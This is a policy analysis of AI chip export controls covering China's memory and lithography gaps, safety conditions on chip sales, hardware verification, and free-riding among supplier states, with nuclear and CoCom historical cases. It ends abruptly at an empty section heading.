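Huawei's output of Ascend AI chips depends mainly on how much high-bandwidth memory it can get. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of this memory in the last months of 2024, before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips for that year, only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China, and half use a slower kind of memory.

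CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT started 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, and will start 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Its memory is about two generations behind the best, however, and Nvidia is learning to get more compute out of each gigabyte. Epoch AI's comparison of Nvidia with a Huawei limited to Chinese high-bandwidth memory separates the two effects:

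| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute (the two multiplied) | about 200 times | about 100 times |

China could therefore close most of the gap in memory and still produce only 1% as much compute as Nvidia. Under these assumptions, Huawei would make the equivalent of just under a million H100s in 2028, plus whatever it could add with smuggled stacks and slower memory. That base figure is not much more than it makes in 2026 with the stockpile, slower memory and some smuggling. In an optimistic case for 2030, with 18 times as many wafers going into high-bandwidth memory as at the end of 2026, Huawei's output would reach 12–18% of Nvidia's likely output in 2028.

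### Lithography

Chinese companies have the furthest to go in lithography. The older of the two relevant kinds, immersion deep ultraviolet, focuses light through a layer of water and can produce 7-nanometre chips with repeated passes. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (July 2026) reported that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna was leading mass production of such machines. The planned volume is low for mass production. China plans to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), while James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts ASML's output at 130 a year.

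China also has a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, completed in early 2025. It generates the light it needs, but had not made a working chip when Reuters reported on it late that year. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* reports that engineers built it partly from parts salvaged from older machines and are struggling to match the mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make. The government hopes for working chips by 2028, though Reuters considered 2030 more realistic. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up presented a separate light source with mostly Chinese parts. It produced 15 watts (Li 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*), whereas ASML needed about 250 watts for mass production.

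China would still have to get from a prototype that makes working chips to commercial production. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses ASML's history to estimate how long that takes. TSMC began making 5-nanometre chips with extreme ultraviolet light in 2020, 23 years after an industry consortium started commercial development. Counting 23 years from China's own start, in 2015 or 2021, gives 2038 or 2044. A second method compares China's 2025 prototype with the ASML demonstration tools it resembles, which date from 2006–2008. Those tools came 12 to 14 years before TSMC's 5-nanometre production, so China would reach the same stage in 2037–2039. The same methods put commercial production of 7-nanometre chips on Chinese immersion machines in the mid-2030s.

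These forecasts rely on a single company's history. Chinese engineers can skip ASML's dead ends, hire its former employees, steal its secrets, and use AI for software and simulation. But they have weaker suppliers, and Chinese companies make less than 1% of the light-sensitive chemicals even for some older machines. The bank UBS is more optimistic about immersion machines and expects high-volume production in two to five years, but it agrees that extreme ultraviolet machines are unlikely within a decade. The two forecasts for immersion machines conflict less than they seem, because a factory can produce machines years before chipmakers can use them for reliable 7-nanometre production.

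### Does denial speed up substitution?

Critics of the controls argue that denial gives Chinese suppliers a protected market. While Chinese chipmakers could buy from ASML, they had little reason to risk a production line on a domestic machine. SMEE, for years China's leading lithography company, built a prototype 90-nanometre machine in 2011 and has sold hardly any since. The controls changed what customers buy. The memory maker YMTC got about half its equipment from American suppliers before the 2022 restrictions, and is now moving to factories with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce. Li (2026) reports in *China's DUV shock* that Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has registered capital of about $1 billion.

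Something similar is happening in software. Shan and Patel write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026) that DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs, while Huawei has no leading AI developer of its own to test its chips. DeepSeek's engineers therefore write code for Huawei's hardware, and Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on that hardware by 2027 or 2028.

Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing was pursuing self-sufficiency anyway. SMEE began in 2002 as part of a state programme, the government launched another lithography drive in 2008, and in 2015 it made extreme ultraviolet machines a national goal. That was four years before Washington persuaded the Netherlands to block the first sale of one to China. Beijing's recent restrictions on H200 imports also suggest that it can protect its chipmakers without American export controls. On this view, the controls add little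 to China's determination but deprive it of the tools it needs. Epoch AI concludes that they have made it "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei to compete.

The timing of Chinese investment can't settle the argument, because the controls coincided with a worldwide boom in demand for AI chips. Spending is also an unreliable measure of progress. China has announced $43 billion for domestic extreme ultraviolet lithography, but CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* argues that such funding often leads to duplicate projects and keeps technically hopeless ones going. UBS treats a surge in Chinese lithography patents as a sign of maturity, but a company can patent a component long before it has a working machine. Some announcements may be meant to convince Washington that the restrictions are futile, according to Ahn Jin-ho, a lithography specialist at Hanyang University, in *China talks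 up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo 2026).

In the New York Fed paper *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva (2024) examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. These suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some the controls did not target. The paper found no sign that they moved the business home or to friendly countries. The suppliers lost a combined $130 billion in market value, and their profits, bank borrowing and employment fell.

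This supports part of the protected-market argument, since Chinese competitors could bid for more customers than Washington had meant to cut off. Lower profits may also leave American companies with less money for research. But the paper measures what happened to American suppliers, so it doesn't show whether Chinese companies made equally good products.

Better evidence on innovation comes from a case in which China was the supplier. Alfaro, Fadinger, Schymik and Virananda (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, found that Chinese restrictions on rare earth exports led to a surge in innovation and exports in the industries outside China that use rare earths most. Denying supplies can clearly redirect research. But those industries could still buy the world's best equipment, whereas the controls on China also cover many of the tools it needs to make substitutes.

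Both sides may be right about different products. Denial mainly creates customers for a substitute if the buyer can get what it needs to make one, as seems to have happened with Chinese etching tools and software for Ascend chips. More customers don't help much when the substitute depends on other goods that the club withholds. This is Huawei's situation, because it has enough buyers but lacks memory and advanced manufacturing.

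### Why equipment controls last longer

A state that can't buy chips but can buy the machines to make them can build its own factories, much as India built a supercomputer from imported chips. Learning to build the machines takes longer. An extreme ultraviolet machine has more than 100,000 components, and its maker, ASML, relies on 5,100 suppliers. ASML's engineers also improved the machines by working with chipmakers that were using them in production, and a beginner has to repeat much of that process. Withholding a machine also has a longer effect than withholding an AI chip, because the machine stays useful for longer.

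This advantage depends on acting early. China imported about 180 deep ultraviolet machines between 2021 and 2024, and SMIC uses machines of this type to make its most advanced chips. China can still buy one immersion model that can make 7-nanometre chips, though a bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would try to stop these sales. The suppliers disagree about how far such controls should go.

Equipment controls also leave gaps. Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits to fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing. Most of the machines that bond the layers are outside the controls. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Huawei doesn't expect to use the method in Ascend chips until 2030, and large, hot AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. Still, if the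 method works and the club has not controlled the bonding machines by then, the club could lose some of its leverage over transistor density.

### Could selling chips slow China down?

Some opponents of strict controls would let Nvidia sell to China to weaken Huawei, and the argument has some support. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Chinese developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, so each sale could take revenue from Huawei and remove a reason to improve its software. SMEE's long failure also suggests that access to better foreign machines can keep a domestic rival small.

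For now, though, Huawei can sell about as many chips as it can make, so H200 imports would add to China's compute without reducing Huawei's output, at least until the memory shortage eases. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 at 8-bit work, so those chips would provide more than three times Huawei's 2026 output.

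Beijing can also limit the effect of American sales. It can restrict imports, as it has with the H200, and finance domestic chipmakers whatever their revenue. It has good reason to do both if it expects Washington to cut off supply again. Sales would probably slow Huawei's software more than its hardware, since developers with plenty of Nvidia chips would have less reason to write code for Ascend. But to keep those developers, the United States would have to keep supplying good enough chips, which would give up much of the advantage that the controls protect.

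The case is different for older lithography machines, because each one adds to Chinese chip production for years. ASML's sales before the controls helped keep SMEE, a rival toolmaker, out of the market, but they also gave China machines it now uses to make chips.

### Other producers and better algorithms

New producers outside China are a smaller threat to the club. Rapidus, a state-backed Japanese company developing 2-nanometre chips, uses ASML machines and is in a likely member state. The Tata group's factory, India's first large commercial chip plant, is for 28-nanometre and older processes, far behind those used for advanced AI chips. Two American start-ups, xLight and Substrate, are working on new light sources for chipmaking. If either succeeds, the club would gain a supplier. A project at Tsinghua University in China to generate the light with a particle accelerator would reduce the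 club's leverage more if it succeeded, but it is also at an early stage.

More efficient algorithms reduce how many chips a developer needs for a given task. For example, DeepSeek designed V4 to use less compute and memory on long texts, and Epoch AI notes that new methods might let chips with slower memory handle more of the workload. The same methods would also help Nvidia's customers, so they would not by themselves close the gap between the leaders and everyone else.

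Better methods shorten the delay before a developer with fewer chips can match a particular model. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's output of compute at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as in the estimate that CNAS cites, a developer with a twenty-fifth of a rival's compute would match the rival's current model in about three years through better methods alone. But the headline *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the lag that Chinese models may face at no more than nine months. Chinese developers are much closer than Huawei's output would suggest, partly because they also use foreign chips, at home and through rented data centres, and learn from the outputs of American models.

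## Can access to AI chips be made conditional on safety commitments?

The conditions suppliers attach to a chip sale fall into three kinds. A diversion condition is meant to keep the chips, or remote use of them, from anyone the supplier has refused. A concession is an economic or political favour in return for the sale, such as investment in the supplier's country. A safety condition governs how the buyer develops AI, for instance by requiring it to test models for dangerous abilities before release.

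All three are easy to confuse because they can involve audits and government assurances. But a company could keep every chip in its declared building, turn away every Chinese customer, invest billions in the United States, and still train a dangerous model without testing it.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have capped chip exports to most countries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes its three tiers. Eighteen allies and partners, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, could import AI chips freely. China, Russia and other arms-embargoed states could not expect any. Every other country, from Switzerland to Yemen, was in the middle tier and could import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s through 2027. Because the cap applied to total computing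 performance, it allowed only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer, faster GB300s.

Companies could exceed the caps by becoming Validated End Users, which BIS approves in advance so that exporters don't need a licence for each shipment. BIS had opened this programme to data centres in 2024. Under the framework, an approved company from the middle tier could install up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. An approved American company could build data centres in most countries, but had to keep half its AI compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

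Universal approval, the kind open to companies from the top tier, came with 19 requirements. Companies had to report installations, guard chips in transit, vet staff and dispose of old hardware securely. The strictest requirements protected model weights from theft. Companies also had to notify the authorities when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. This was the closest the framework came to a safety condition, though notice of a training run doesn't show whether the model is safe. According to CSIS, the main worry was that a subsidiary would train such a model and send the weights to China.

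*The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) describes the rule as a compromise between controlling the technology, promoting American exports, and gaining leverage over undecided countries. A middle-tier government could double its chip cap by signing an agreement with Washington. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Days before the deadline, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and said it would rescind and replace it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*).

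### The Gulf agreements

The Gulf agreements began with a company deal. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates. The two companies signed an assurance agreement after negotiations involving both governments, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They promised to follow American export law and prevent diversion. A joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. G42 also removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies. In September 2024 the U.S. government approved chips for a facility in the Emirates that Microsoft operates.

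The two governments' plan of May 2025 is much larger, at 500,000 chips a year. About 400,000 would go to American companies operating in the Emirates and about 100,000 to G42. Saudi Arabia's state-owned company Humain announced a first purchase of 18,000 GB300s. Chavez expected the licences for both countries to forbid Chinese technology and staff, and to require activity logs, audits and American inspection rights. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements.

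American inspectors could in principle use these rights to check how an operator trains its models, but the reported terms give them no standard to apply. The text of the Microsoft–G42 agreement is not public and may include terms that have not been reported.

No Gulf company had become a Validated End User by October 2025, although the programme was designed for large foreign data centres like theirs. Chavez suggests that the requirements were too strict or that governments preferred tailor-made deals. The programme would not have added a safety condition, and it gives American officials little information about how operators allocate computing power or train models.

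### The withdrawn draft and the current rules

In late February 2026, the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft rule that would have required American permission for nearly all AI chip exports, including those to close allies, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The department said it was discussing how to formalise its approach in the Middle East.

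The conditions grew with the size of the order. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that even installations of under 1,000 chips could need a licence. To qualify for an exemption, the exporter would have to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have to use software that prevented the chips from being linked to others in a cluster. For installations of up to 100,000 chips, the buyer's government would have to give assurances, as Saudi Arabia already had to. Larger installations could also require visits by American officials.

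For orders of more than 200,000 GB300s, the host country would have had to make security commitments and "matching" investments in American AI infrastructure, though the draft set no ratio, according to TrendForce, citing Bloomberg. *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (Freifeld, 2026) instead describes the investments and security guarantees as alternatives. The software limit might have had some safety benefit, since a buyer can't train the largest models on chips it can't link, but it applied only to the smallest orders.

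The department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason. Three days later it opened a new phase of the American AI Exports Program, which a 2025 executive order had created to promote sales. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) reports that the programme invites consortia led by American companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for export. The order directed a government group to coordinate diplomacy and financing, but Chavez points out that it assigned nobody to monitor how buyers use the technology.

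No general replacement for the framework exists, so narrower rules apply. Exporters need licences to ship advanced AI chips to arms-embargoed countries, and have needed them for parts of the Middle East and Central Asia since 2023. Under the January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, but not any AI model, before export, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Applications to ship H200s to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial, so the chips have to pass through the United States. The law firm Pillsbury describes the 25% tariff they face there, which is in effect a charge on the sale.

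The November 2026 rule on remote access requires licences for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027. None of the reported terms of these measures requires a buyer to test its models or refrain from dangerous training.

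| Measure | Diversion conditions | Concessions | Safety conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Framework (never enforced) | Caps and security requirements | Fewer supply ties to China; most American compute stays at home or with allies | None, but notice of very large training runs |
| Validated End User programme for data centres | Advance approval, audits, reports | None | None |
| Gulf agreements | Limits on Chinese involvement, logs, inspections | Investment and closer ties with US companies | None published |
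| Draft rule of 2026 (withdrawn) | Monitoring, government assurances, visits | Investment in American AI infrastructure for the largest orders | None |
| American AI Exports Program | Security standards | Adoption of American technology packages | None announced |
| H200 policy for China | Laboratory test of the chips | 25% tariff | None |
| Remote-access rule | Licences for large-scale rental to Chinese companies | None | None |

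### How a safety condition would work

A safety condition starts with a stated standard. For the Gulf company that wants 100,000 chips, the supplier might require tests for specified dangerous abilities on any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act already presumes that models above this threshold pose a systemic risk. But such a threshold misses cheap changes to finished models. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents, undermined a model's safeguards.

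Next, the company has to produce evidence, such as test results, electricity data and records of which chips ran together and for how long. The records need to be continuous because the company's chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about three days, and an inspector who visited every three months would see few runs in progress.

An inspector then checks the evidence. The joint Microsoft-G42 committee isn't independent enough to do this, because both companies profit from the project. Nuclear suppliers can rely on the IAEA, whose full-scope safeguards are the precedent for this kind of condition, but no equivalent agency exists for AI. Export-control officers can count chips and read contracts, but most of them could not judge whether a company had tested a model properly.

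If the inspector finds a breach, a named official or body has to decide whether to stop supply. The response can depend on how serious the breach is. A late report might delay the next delivery, while a hidden training run might end deliveries altogether. After a complete cutoff, the buyer has little reason to keep admitting inspectors, so the supplier also loses information. Gomes argues similarly that restrictions in general, without a supervised alternative, lead users to move to places where auditors can't follow.

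Finally, a buyer that breaks the rules needs a way to regain access to chips. It might have to hand over the records of the hidden run, test the resulting model and pass several surprise inspections before deliveries resumed. Without such terms, it would gain nothing by obeying the rules later.

### What hardware can show

A chip registry, the first step in Belfield's plan, lets an inspector find out which chips are missing from a data centre, but not what the others are being used for. Location verification measures how quickly a chip answers a coded signal from a trusted server. Signals cover about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most about 100 kilometres of fibre away. Network delays can only make a chip seem more distant. A smuggler could fake a nearby location only by stealing the secret key the chip uses to sign its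 replies.

CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Beijing, but not always accurate enough to tell whether it is in Singapore or just across the strait in Johor.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software estimates where chips are from signal delays and data about the servers, and covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). That is less than 2% of the chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 alone. Nvidia did not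 say when the requirement would begin.

On-chip licensing, which makes a chip depend on regularly renewed permissions, would give a supplier some control over the chip after delivery. For example, the supplier could allow full speed only for training runs that the operator had declared. But banks and hospitals may depend on the same chips, so few governments would want a foreign supplier to be able to turn those chips off. Anyone who stole the supplier's signing key could also keep unlicensed chips running.

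The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make some of these checks compulsory. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require that exported chips have a security mechanism that can show whether they have been illegally diverted. The department could accept either location signals or "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that an owner warned of an audit could move incriminating equipment first. The Act deals only with diversion, so its checks would verify a chip's location but not whether the chip is being used safely.

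Companies have said different things in public and in private about whether location checks are feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him the company could do the checks, though never in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

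The Act was close to becoming law on 5 December 2026. Two days earlier Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include the three bills.

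### Delivered chips keep running

A reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, so a nuclear supplier can eventually shut it down by withholding fuel. An AI chip needs only electricity and maintenance, so unless it has an on-chip licence, its supplier can only threaten to withhold future deliveries. That threat weakens as the supplier completes an order.

Suppose the Gulf company will receive its 100,000 chips in five equal deliveries, each worth $1 billion more to it than the price it pays. A secret training run would also be worth $1 billion, and inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting it. If the company broke the rules after the first delivery, it would risk losing the other four, an expected loss of $2 billion. After the third, the expected loss equals the gain, and after the fourth it is only $500 million. The company would therefore gain by waiting for the fourth delivery and then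 breaking the rules. Better inspection can postpone this point, but after the fifth delivery the supplier has nothing left to withhold except future orders.

A supplier can keep more control by letting its own companies operate the chips. Microsoft runs its cloud service inside G42's data centre, so it could cut off a customer without removing any hardware. Most of the chips planned for the Emirates would also go to American operators, but Humain intends to run its Nvidia chips itself. Even with an American operator, the host country usually controls the building, and Chavez warns that its sovereignty over the site could override American influence.

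The supplier also has to be willing to carry out its threat. Revoking a licence does political and financial damage, and officials usually do it only after a serious breach. Gulf money helps finance American AI companies, so a cutoff could hurt them as well. Chavez describes how a site might outgrow its original approval through a series of small additions, none of which seems important enough to cause a dispute.

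### Will compliance bring supply?

The buyer bears the burden of compliance before it knows whether the supplier will keep its promise. This lowers the greatest burden it will accept from V − A, the value of access minus that of the best alternative, to q × (V − A), where q is the buyer's estimate of the chance that compliance will bring supply. In the earlier example, if the buyer puts that chance at 50%, the limit falls from $3 billion to $1.5 billion.

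The American record gives buyers some reason to doubt that meeting conditions will get them chips. The Diffusion Framework offered middle-tier companies a published way to obtain hundreds of thousands of chips, but BIS abandoned it before they could use it. The replacement never arrived, and the 2026 draft lasted about two weeks after it was officially posted. G42's experience is more encouraging, since it received American chips after cutting ties with Chinese companies. But five months after the larger Emirati project was announced, Washington had still not authorised the chips for it.

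Analysts disagree about how clearly the supplier should state its terms. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy criticise the framework for not mentioning a route from the middle tier to the top, but would keep the required reforms vague to preserve American bargaining power. Chavez recommends transparent criteria for access. Vagueness suits a safety condition badly, though it may help in a trade negotiation. A government can't write a safety law to meet an unknown standard, and it may suspect that Washington will ask for an investment as well once the law has passed.

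Congress could also block a sale the president had promised. Another of the bills now joining the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress 30 days to stop licences for some advanced chips. It would also ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, according to Faisal. During that time the United States couldn't offer China those chips in return for safety commitments.

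### Standards at home

Suppliers can legally demand more of buyers than of their own companies. The nuclear-armed members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group require other states to accept full-scope safeguards, but don't accept them themselves. Whether or not it was fair to importers, a similar double standard for AI would miss most of the computing power. Gomes cites 2025 figures showing that about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance was in the United States and 15% was in China. A condition that applied only to other countries would cover the remaining tenth, and a company that found it too strict could train its model in the United States instead.

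A government also learns how to enforce a standard by applying it at home. If its own regulators have never checked a developer's safety tests, it will have few experienced inspectors to send abroad and little evidence that the tests work. Importers may then suspect that the safety conditions are really meant to protect the supplier's own AI companies.

The Netherlands is better placed in this respect than the United States. As an EU member, it can point to the AI Act, whose rules for the largest models also apply to European developers. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large AI developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, but a state law is a weak basis for a national export policy. Washington could instead require the same tests from anyone who operates a large cluster, at home or abroad. It would need legal powers beyond export controls, which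 don't cover an ordinary sale from Nvidia to an American company's data centre in Texas.

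## Why do members of a supplier club undercut one another?

Each member of a supplier club may want the others to refuse a dangerous sale but still gain by making the sale itself. This is a form of free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit without helping to provide it.

### A game with two suppliers

Suppose suppliers A and B each decide whether to deny a buyer or sell to it. The sale is worth 10, which they split if both sell. If either or both sell, each supplier loses security worth 7. The table gives A's payoff first.

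| | B denies | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A denies | 0, 0 | −7, 3 |
| A sells | 3, −7 | −2, −2 |

If B denies, A gets 3 by selling and nothing by denying. If B sells, A loses 7 in security whatever it does, so it prefers to sell as well and end up with −2. A therefore does better by selling in either case, and so does B. Both sell and end up with −2, although each would have been better off if both had denied. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here for any security cost between 5 and 10. Below 5, both suppliers gain even when both sell, so they have no reason to form a club.

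Repetition can help suppliers keep to the agreement. Suppose they face the same choice every year, and each denies the sale until the other sells, then sells every year after that. A supplier that breaks the agreement gains 3 this year and loses 2 in every later year. If it gives next year's payoff a weight *w* relative to this year's, the later losses are worth 2*w*/(1 − *w*) today, which equals or exceeds the gain only if *w* is at least 0.6. The weight will be lower if the government might soon lose office, or if the order is so large that nothing like it will come again. Slow detection raises the required weight to about 0.77 if B needs two years to notice, because A collects the 3 twice.

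Payments can discourage selling even when suppliers are impatient. If both suppliers are denying, paying one of them 3 to deny removes its temptation to sell, because it then gets 3 whether it denies or sells. If the other supplier is selling, it would take a payment of 5 to persuade it to deny. Fines of 3 and 5 on a seller would have the same effects.

If the security loss is 12 instead of 7, a lone seller ends up with −2, so A prefers to deny as long as B does. Mutual denial is then stable without payments or punishments, but only if each supplier trusts the other to deny. If B sells, A gets −12 by denying and −7 by selling, so a supplier that expects to be undercut will sell too. A does better by denying only if it thinks the chance that B will deny is at least five in seven, or about 71%. A club can raise that trust just by letting members see what the others are doing.

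If a seller outside the club will supply the buyer anyway, each member loses 12 even if both deny. A member that sells alongside the outsider gets half the orders and nets −7, so trust between the members no longer keeps them from selling. But if the outsider's product is much worse and does only 1 unit of damage, a member that sells the better product earns 10 and adds 11 units of damage, so each member still does better to deny if the other does. A better Huawei chip would therefore weaken discipline inside a chip club as well as the club's leverage over China.

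### West Germany and Brazil

On 27 June 1975, West Germany agreed to help Brazil build eight nuclear power plants over 15 years and to supply the technology for enriching and reprocessing nuclear fuel. The deal was worth about 12 billion marks, the largest single export in German history, according to *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021). Brazil had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany already belonged to the group of suppliers meeting in London, which had not yet agreed on its guidelines.

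The United States had asked West Germany to wait for the suppliers to agree. In March, the West German ambassador replied that they were unlikely to do so and that, given the "legitimate interests of our nuclear industry", his government should not delay any longer (US State Department's *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy*). At a later meeting, American officials warned that the sale to Brazil would put commercial pressure on other suppliers to offer sensitive technology as a "sweetener" for reactor orders. The West Germans answered that Brazil would not buy the reactors without it (US State Department's *Telegram 5604 From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany*). Their answer supported the American warning, because enrichment and reprocessing had won the order and the next supplier would have good reason to offer them too.

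Bandarra argues that West Germany's motives were mostly domestic. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's new government expected the deal to create more than 100,000 jobs and double the country's share of the world reactor market, so the sale was worth much more than the profit on the contract. West German officials also thought the security risk was low because Brazil had accepted international inspection of everything it received, so in the game's terms they did not believe they were giving up 7 to earn 10.

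The deal also survived because governments feared that other sellers would take the business. The US Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, put little pressure on West Germany, partly because he expected that "Paris would step in" if the agreement failed. Schmidt later made the same argument to the Dutch, who were holding up uranium supplies for the Brazilian reactors. He said that if they kept refusing, Brazil might turn to France or the United States. Both countries belonged to the same supplier club as West Germany.

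A veto did stop one part of the sale. Brazil had wanted gas centrifuges from Urenco, which belonged to West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands. Exports needed the consent of all three governments, and the British and Dutch refused. West Germany instead offered the jet nozzle, an experimental enrichment method that it alone controlled. West German officials said the method was too inefficient to be useful for weapons, but South Africa later used a version of it to make nuclear explosives.

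The London group did not prevent the sale, and President Carter pressed West Germany to withdraw from it in 1977 without success. By then West Germany had signed a very similar agreement with Iran, according to the Wilson Center's *West Germany's Secret Nuclear Assistance to Iran*, so the American warning about precedent had some basis. Brazil completed only one of the eight plants, and the jet nozzle never became commercially viable. Bandarra attributes the slowdown to changed priorities in Brazil and West Germany, while another Wilson Center history stresses the constraints that foreign governments imposed.

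### Toshiba and Kongsberg

CoCom's members could veto a sale only if the exporting government brought it to the committee. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes a case from 1976, when an American company applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington first refused, then changed its mind because the Soviets could get such presses from France. CoCom turned the American company down because France had never admitted to its own sales, so the member that followed the procedure lost the order. Wrubel adds that the United States used to overlook its allies' evasions for fear that pressure would break up the committee.

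The Toshiba-Kongsberg case ended that tolerance. A spy ring had told the Soviet Union that the US Navy was tracking Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. Making quieter propellers required more precise machine tools, and in 1980 a Soviet trade organisation began looking for them through a small Japanese trading company. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba, agreed in 1981 to sell four milling machines that could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once. The Norwegian state-owned company Kongsberg supplied the computers to control them.

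CoCom's rules banned machine tools with three or more such axes. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese licensing authority that its machines had two, and Kongsberg told Norway that its computers were for a less capable model. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) puts the price of the milling machines at $17.4 million. Toshiba Machine sold four more, with five axes, for $10.7 million in 1983. The sales became public only in 1987.

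Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, and King's College London considers the figure hard to determine. Even the lowest estimate is about 35 times what the Soviet Union paid for the eight machines. The companies bore almost none of that cost, so they had a much stronger reason to sell than their governments did. The game treats each supplier as a single actor, but in this case two companies deceived the officials who were supposed to refuse the sale. However, Wrubel cites press reports that Japanese officials had advised Toshiba Machine on how to get around the rules.

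Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. These penalties did not satisfy the US Congress. The case added to existing resentment there that American companies were losing business to foreign competitors whose products US export law could not restrict (Bown 2023). Some members smashed Toshiba radios on the Capitol lawn, and the Senate backed a ban of two to five years on all imports from both corporate groups.

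The Reagan administration objected that punishing allies' companies might make the allies less willing to take part in CoCom. Large American companies that depended on Toshiba's products also lobbied against the ban. Apple, for example, had no other supplier for one of its printers. The final sanctions were narrower. *Executive Order 12661* (National Archives, 1988) barred the US government from buying from the Toshiba and Kongsberg groups for three years, but it banned imports only from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company. Congress also created standing penalties for foreign companies that committed serious violations after August 1988, including a ban on government contracts with their parents and affiliates, according to the statute on govinfo.

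Japan began strengthening its controls well before the American sanctions took effect. It raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five and planned to increase its licensing inspectors from 34 to 80. Nearly three years after the scandal, a study published by the National Academies found Japan committed to a "far more rigorous and visible system" than ever before. American pressure probably contributed, but so did embarrassment in Japan, where police raided Toshiba's offices and the heads of the parent company resigned.

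### The India exemption

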